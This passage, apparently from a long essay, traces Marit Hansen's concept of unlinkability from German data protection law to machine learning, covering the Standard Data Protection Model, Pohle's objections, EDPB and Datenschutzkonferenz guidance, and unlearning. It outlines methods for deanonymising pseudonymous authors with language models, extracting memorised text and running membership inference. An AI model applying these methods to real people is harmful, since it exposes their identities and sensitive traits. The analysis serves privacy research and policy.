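Schleswig-Holstein was among the states that put the goals into law. In the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Landesdatenschutzgesetzes und des Landesverfassungsschutzgesetzes* (2011), the state government proposed updating the technical and organisational standards. The new act took effect in early 2012, according to the ULD's *Vorstellungen und Erwartungen an die Politik* (2012). It applied until the GDPR took over in May 2018. The GDPR's principles include purpose limitation and data minimisation, but not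 unlinkability by name.

The German authorities connect the two through their Standard Data Protection Model, a method for turning the GDPR's requirements into technical and organisational measures. They endorsed a trial version in November 2016, with Bavaria abstaining, according to the title page of the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2016). The current version appears to be 3.1, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Das Standard-Datenschutzmodell* (2024), adopted on 14 May 2024. Rost leads the working group that edits it. Because the model is the authorities' joint work, its contents may not all reflect Hansen's views.

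It has seven goals, because data minimisation is now a separate goal. Unlinkability therefore no longer covers everything Zwingelberg and Hansen had included in it, and its main legal counterpart is purpose limitation.

Its German name has changed too. In 2010 the authorities asked for *Nichtverkettbarkeit*, meaning that data cannot be linked, but the model uses *Nichtverkettung*, meaning that nobody links them. The federal commissioner's English summary, BfDI's *The standard data protection model*, translates the newer term as "No concatenation". On a literal reading, an organisation that could merge two databases but doesn't would meet the newer goal and fail the older one. In practice the difference is smaller, because the model also includes measures that make merging harder, such as pseudonyms and separate systems.

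The Datenschutzkonferenz states that the model adds no requirements to data protection law, so it is narrower than what Hansen has argued for with others. Zwingelberg and Hansen discuss regional statistics on energy use, which may not be personal data at all. They think such statistics may still need unlinkability, so that nobody connects the figures with personal data, and intervenability, in case someone uses them to sort people by region. The model covers neither need unless personal data are involved. If the EU narrowed its definition of personal data, *Nichtverkettung* would also apply to less data.

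### Pohle's objection

Jörg Pohle, a researcher at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, argues in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* that engineers often redefine words such as "privacy" and "anonymity" without telling anyone outside their field. For example, researchers who anonymise statistics try to protect them against outsiders, whereas data protection law also treats the organisation holding the data as an attacker. Pohle regards privacy as a contested concept, and thinks that promising "privacy by design" without saying which kind makes as little sense as promising "democracy by design".

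That example does not apply to Pfitzmann and Hansen, who treat anyone as a possible attacker, including the system's operator. Pohle mentions the work of Hansen, Jensen and Rost only in passing, as one of many approaches. But the history of the word "unlinkability" supports his general complaint. A lawyer who hears that a system provides unlinkability may expect purpose limitation, when the engineer has only shown that an outsider cannot match two messages.

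The best reply is that the authorities have published their translation of the law into goals. Pohle himself proposes translating legal requirements into terms engineers understand, and mapping which techniques satisfy which requirements. The Standard Data Protection Model does much of this. It extracts 23 central requirements from the GDPR, assigns them to goals, and lists measures for each goal. Porcedda's *‘Privacy by Design’ in EU Law* (2018) matches the protection goals with the essence of the EU rights to private life and data protection. Readers can therefore check and dispute the legal meaning given to a goal.

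Even so, the translation changes what the engineers' terms mean. For Hansen, Jensen and Rost, integrity means that nobody can alter data or services unnoticed or without authority. In the model, it also means that automated decisions must not discriminate, a meaning few security engineers would infer from the term.

Pohle (2016) raises a more basic challenge in *Personal Data Not Found*, arguing that data protection should focus on decisions about people instead of personal data. For Petersen, the main issue would then be the bank's refusal, regardless of how the data behind it was combined. The Standard Data Protection Model covers such decisions mainly through integrity and intervenability, with little role for unlinkability.

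## Big data and machine-learning training data

In *The terms of anonymity*, Hansen says that she and Pfitzmann developed their vocabulary for communication networks and "never really addressed database terminology". They later noticed the gap and added a description of the setting, but she thinks discussions of big data would not fit their paper's structure.

### From messages to databases

Pfitzmann and Hansen's assumption that content stays hidden does not suit a database, because somebody has to read the data. Hansen says in the interview that people cannot work well with encrypted data, so any analysis has to start from the information they can see.

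Hansen gives the example of a medical database. If it is linked to another data set, it may be very easy to tell whom the entries concern. She gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a database of 50,000 patients contains no names, only diagnoses, sex and full date of birth. If the patients' births are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 58,400 combinations of sex and birth date, and about 42 per cent of the patients have a combination that no other patient shares. Anyone with a list of the same people's names, sexes and birth dates can then attach a diagnosis to each of these patients. If the database replaced the full date of birth with the year, about 312 patients would share each combination, and the list would identify hardly anyone.

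In 2010, Pfitzmann and Hansen were more confident that their terms would transfer. They wrote that the same terminology could cover people who query a database or shop online, if one replaced "sender", "recipient" and "message" with more general words. The definition of linkability does transfer, since a record can be an item of interest just as a message can. Measurement is harder to transfer. They concede that anyone who wants to quantify anonymity must describe the system in detail, which may be possible for some small databases but often isn't for large open systems. The figure of 42 per cent holds for one list of names, and nobody can list every other data set that someone might link to the medical one.

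In the interview, Hansen accepts that no amount of effort will make data anonymous if observers can see enough, and that perhaps only a person outside society could be anonymous. She is more hopeful about data protection, because the law has introduced a right to be forgotten and technical tools are improving. She rejects the view, which she calls American, that people are responsible for whatever they disclose. She argues that nobody can defend themselves against so many organisations, so the organisations must give guarantees and face lawsuits or fines if they break them.

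### Matching authors by what they write

In a footnote, Pfitzmann and Hansen warn that an observer can link messages by their content. Someone who can read two texts may notice the same structure, favourite phrases or grammatical mistakes, "even without deep semantical analysis". They compare this to a side channel in code-breaking, where a device leaks information its designers did not mean to send.

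Language models now do the deep analysis as well. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used a system to find people who appeared in both of two collections of pseudonymous texts. A language model first extracted clues to identity from each person's texts. The system then searched the other collection for similar profiles, and a model compared the best candidates and accepted or rejected a match. To check the matches, the researchers used people who had linked their Hacker News and LinkedIn profiles themselves, users active in several Reddit film forums, and individual Reddit histories that the researchers had split in two.

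In the best case, the system found 68 per cent of the true matches, and 90 per cent of the matches it proposed were correct. At that level of precision, the best method without language models found almost none. If 1,000 people appeared in both collections, the system would produce 680 correct matches and about 76 false ones. A false match could link someone to a stranger's posts, much as the credit agency linked Karin Petersen to a stranger's unpaid bill.

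People who link their own profiles in public may be less careful than those with something to hide, so the rate for a cautious whistleblower could be much lower. Still, the experiment suggests that using a different pseudonym on each site protects people less than it used to. This prevents matches by name, but the texts can still be used to link the profiles.

### What Hansen says about AI

Hansen discusses AI in a chapter written with Andreas Baur and Felix Bieker for the conference volume *Freiheit in digitalen Infrastrukturen*, edited by Friedewald, Roßnagel and colleagues (2025). The chapter is mainly about power. The large cloud companies control computing capacity, training data and models together, so they can shape what everyone else builds. Companies that offer AI services often assemble them from many suppliers' components and have little influence over those suppliers. Hansen,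 Baur and Bieker argue that the GDPR makes this worse because it does not bind manufacturers that merely supply a product and do not use the data for their own purposes.

Hansen, Baur and Bieker think there is still time to influence how AI infrastructure develops. They suggest that Europe could choose decentralised, specialised systems that take more effort to train, instead of large general models developed by what they call questionable methods. This choice would suit a theory of linkage control because a single-purpose system, unlike a general model, has a clear domain. Their chapter does not make this argument or use the concept of linkability. Hansen does not seem to have applied the concept to training data elsewhere either, so applying it there is an inference from her definitions.

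### Where linking happens in machine learning

If that inference is right, linking can occur when developers merge sources, a model memorises records, someone tests whether a person's data were used for training, or a deployed model combines facts about someone. These cases need different safeguards because the observer and the linked items differ in each.

Developers who combine data sets may link records about the same person, whether or not they mean to. In federated learning, several institutions, such as hospitals, train a shared model without exchanging their records. Each hospital trains on its own patients' data and passes on only the results. This prevents the hospitals from matching patients directly, but the trained model may still reveal something about the patients.

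A model may memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them. Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, prompted commercial models to continue the openings of well-known books. They recovered 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 4 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. This shows that a model can store long passages, though the amount a user can extract varies greatly between products. It is weaker evidence about personal records, because a bestseller probably appears in the training data many times, while a patient's letter to a clinic appears perhaps once.

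In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a text or record and wants to know whether it was in the model's training data. Models tend to predict the data they were trained on slightly better than other data. The attacker therefore trains comparison models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. A positive result links a person to the data set, which can itself be harmful if the data set covers, say, an addiction clinic's patients.

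Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried a powerful version of this test on language models with up to a billion parameters. In realistic conditions it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because of randomness in training, many verdicts on individual texts were no more stable than a coin toss. On Pfitzmann and Hansen's definition, most of these texts would count as unlinkable to the training set at any demanding threshold. A small model that a clinic trains repeatedly on a few hundred records may be much easier to test.

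A language model can also combine facts about a person while it is in use. For example, a user can ask a model with web access to gather what is known about a named person, even if none of it was in the training data. The matching of pseudonymous accounts is another example, since the models linked texts that the researchers supplied. Safeguards applied during training do little against this kind of linking, because it happens only when someone asks for it.

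### When a model counts as anonymous

In *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The Board considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that a user could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

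This test is close to Pfitzmann and Hansen's approach. It depends on what an observer is able to do, and someone must set the threshold for "insignificant", as for "sufficiently" in their definition. A regulator could apply the test using evidence on extraction and membership inference. But it protects only people whose data went into the model. A model that is anonymous in the Board's sense may still be used to infer something about a person who was never in the training set, or to combine facts that a user has pasted in. Data protection law would then apply to the use of the model on that person rather than to the model.

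### The German authorities' guidance

The Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, covered AI development in its *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen* (2025). The guidance is the joint work of the conference's members, which include Hansen's authority. It applies the seven goals of the Standard Data Protection Model to four phases: design, development, introduction and operation. One of these goals is unlinkability, which in the model amounts to purpose limitation.

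The Datenschutzkonferenz considers AI systems very well suited to linking data. Developers can use photographs of faces collected for one task to train a model to classify sex, ethnic origin, mood or possible illnesses such as anorexia. When developers combine data sets, a model can learn connections that were not apparent in any of them. The Datenschutzkonferenz therefore wants developers to train only for the purposes they set at the design stage, and to check whether the system produces unwanted intermediate results or answers questions outside those purposes.

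The Datenschutzkonferenz's concept of linking is wider than matching files. If the law forbids a developer to use people's ethnic origin in the design phase, the conference classifies using a closely correlated variable instead as linking. Elsewhere it gives the postcode as an example of a variable that may stand in for a person's origin. It also says that if the law prohibits processing a piece of data, nobody may derive it from seemingly harmless personal data, even as an intermediate step. A developer could break this rule without merging any two records.

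The authorities see no unlinkability requirements for introduction and operation beyond those for any other IT system. That seems too little, given what language models can do with texts at this stage. The Datenschutzkonferenz covers part of the problem under other goals. Under data minimisation, for example, a system that recommends building plots may output the seller's contact details but not their birthday. Under confidentiality, operators who connect new data sources must check that everyone with access to the system may see them. These rules work for a system with a narrow purpose, but a general assistant has no such purpose until a user types a question, and the user may ask who is behind a pseudonym.

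The guidance also leaves out the legal questions about crawling and scraping the web for training data, although developers merge data from more sources this way than any other.

### Inference without linked records

The hardest case for Hansen's thesis is a model that infers a person's trait from patterns in other people's data. Suppose a supermarket trains a model on the purchases and health data of 100,000 customers who agreed to share them. Of these customers, 8 per cent have diabetes, but the figure is 70 per cent among those who buy a certain combination of three products. Anna, who is not in the training data, buys the same three products on her first visit. Without linking this purchase to any other record about her, the shop raises its estimate that she has diabetes from 8 to 70 per cent and offers her a coupon for glucose tests at the till.

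The Article 29 Working Party, the EU advisory body that preceded the European Data Protection Board, separated such cases from linkability in its *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). It set out three risks to test for in any supposedly anonymous data set. Singling out means isolating an individual's records, linkability means connecting two or more records about the same person or group, and inference means deducing an attribute with significant probability from other attributes. A data set may pass one test and fail another. In these terms, what happened to Anna is inference, which a theory centred on linkability appears to have missed.

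Hansen's 2007 study offers a possible reply, because it lists the "statistical twin" among the sources of information about a person. This is someone who behaves like the person in certain respects, and an analyst assumes that the person also behaves like the twin in others. Hansen and colleagues also list statements about a group to which the person may belong, and contacts of contacts in a social network. They warn that conclusions from such indirect sources are less certain than those from data about the person. The 700 diabetics among every 1,000 customers with that basket are Anna's statistical twins. The shop has related her to them, which is linkage in the study's wide sense.

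Pfitzmann and Hansen's definition leads to the same result, because it makes linkability depend on whether the shop can sufficiently tell that Anna and diabetes belong together. When the shop put the probability at 8 per cent, it knew only what it knew about everybody. At 70 per cent, it may know enough to send her a coupon but not to diagnose her. The Working Party defined linkability more narrowly, as the ability to link records, so it needed a separate test for inference.

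The reply is correct as a matter of definition, but the usual remedies still would not protect Anna. Separate pseudonyms would not help, since the shop needs only one basket. She cannot have her data deleted from the model, because they were never in it. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single person's data noticeably affect the result, but a pattern shared by thousands of customers remains despite the noise. Consent does not protect her either, because the model that exposes her was trained with the consent of other customers.

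A rule about which traits a shop may infer, or what it may do with the inference, could protect Anna. The German authorities' position on substitute variables is one such rule, at least where the law forbids using the trait itself. These rules still count as linkage control in Hansen's sense, because she allows society as well as the individual to set the conditions. But they shift the emphasis away from the software she proposed in 2008 for managing one's own identities, since Anna could manage all of hers perfectly and still get the coupon.

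### De-linking a trained model

Hansen and colleagues also define *de-linking* (*Entkettung*) as removing individual items from data that has already been linked. An organisation can do this by splitting the data between databases with different access rights, deleting items or blocking access to them. Anything that makes an observer less certain of a connection, including false information, also has a de-linking effect. They pair the term with *Unentkettbarkeit*, the impossibility of de-linking, which they call unusual but logically possible.

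How far a model can be de-linked depends on its type. A nearest-neighbour model contains its training records, because it classifies new cases by comparing them with those records. If a patient wants her record removed, the operator can find it and delete it. A neural network does not store the records separately. Training spreads each record's influence over many parameters that other records also shape, so the operator cannot simply delete one patient's contribution.

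The Datenschutzkonferenz nevertheless requires full deletion where the law grants a right to it. If a model "contains" the information, the developer must delete it from the model too. The authorities normally assume that a model contains information that appeared both in its training data and in an output. The developer must then train a new model without the data or use *machine unlearning*, which adjusts the existing model so that it no longer reflects them. An output filter is acceptable only as a temporary measure and does not count as deletion.

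On this point the guidance is stricter than the 2007 concept, in which blocking access is one way to de-link data. The difference depends on whose access is considered. A filter may de-link the patient's data for users, but the company that runs the model can switch the filter off and retrieve the data. Hansen and colleagues had already written that de-linked data may remain linkable for whoever did the de-linking. They also doubted that anyone could guarantee, technically or psychologically, that separated data will never be linked again. Feeding the model false statements about the patient would be no better, because the law also requires personal data to be accurate.

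To prove that unlearning has worked, the developer must show that nobody can use the model to identify the data as part of the training set, which amounts to a failed membership inference test. But evidence from Hayes and colleagues indicates that such tests often fail on large language models even when the text was in the training data. A failed test is therefore weak evidence of unlearning unless the same test succeeded on the same record beforehand. Retraining from scratch gives a stronger guarantee, but it can take months for a large model and does not change copies that others have already downloaded.

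The Datenschutzkonferenz therefore wants developers to prepare for deletion before they train a model. They should prefer models that they can retrain quickly, if these perform well enough. Where developers must tell people that their data has been collected, they should also give those people enough time to exercise their rights before training begins. If a patient objects in that period, the developer only has to remove her record from a database.
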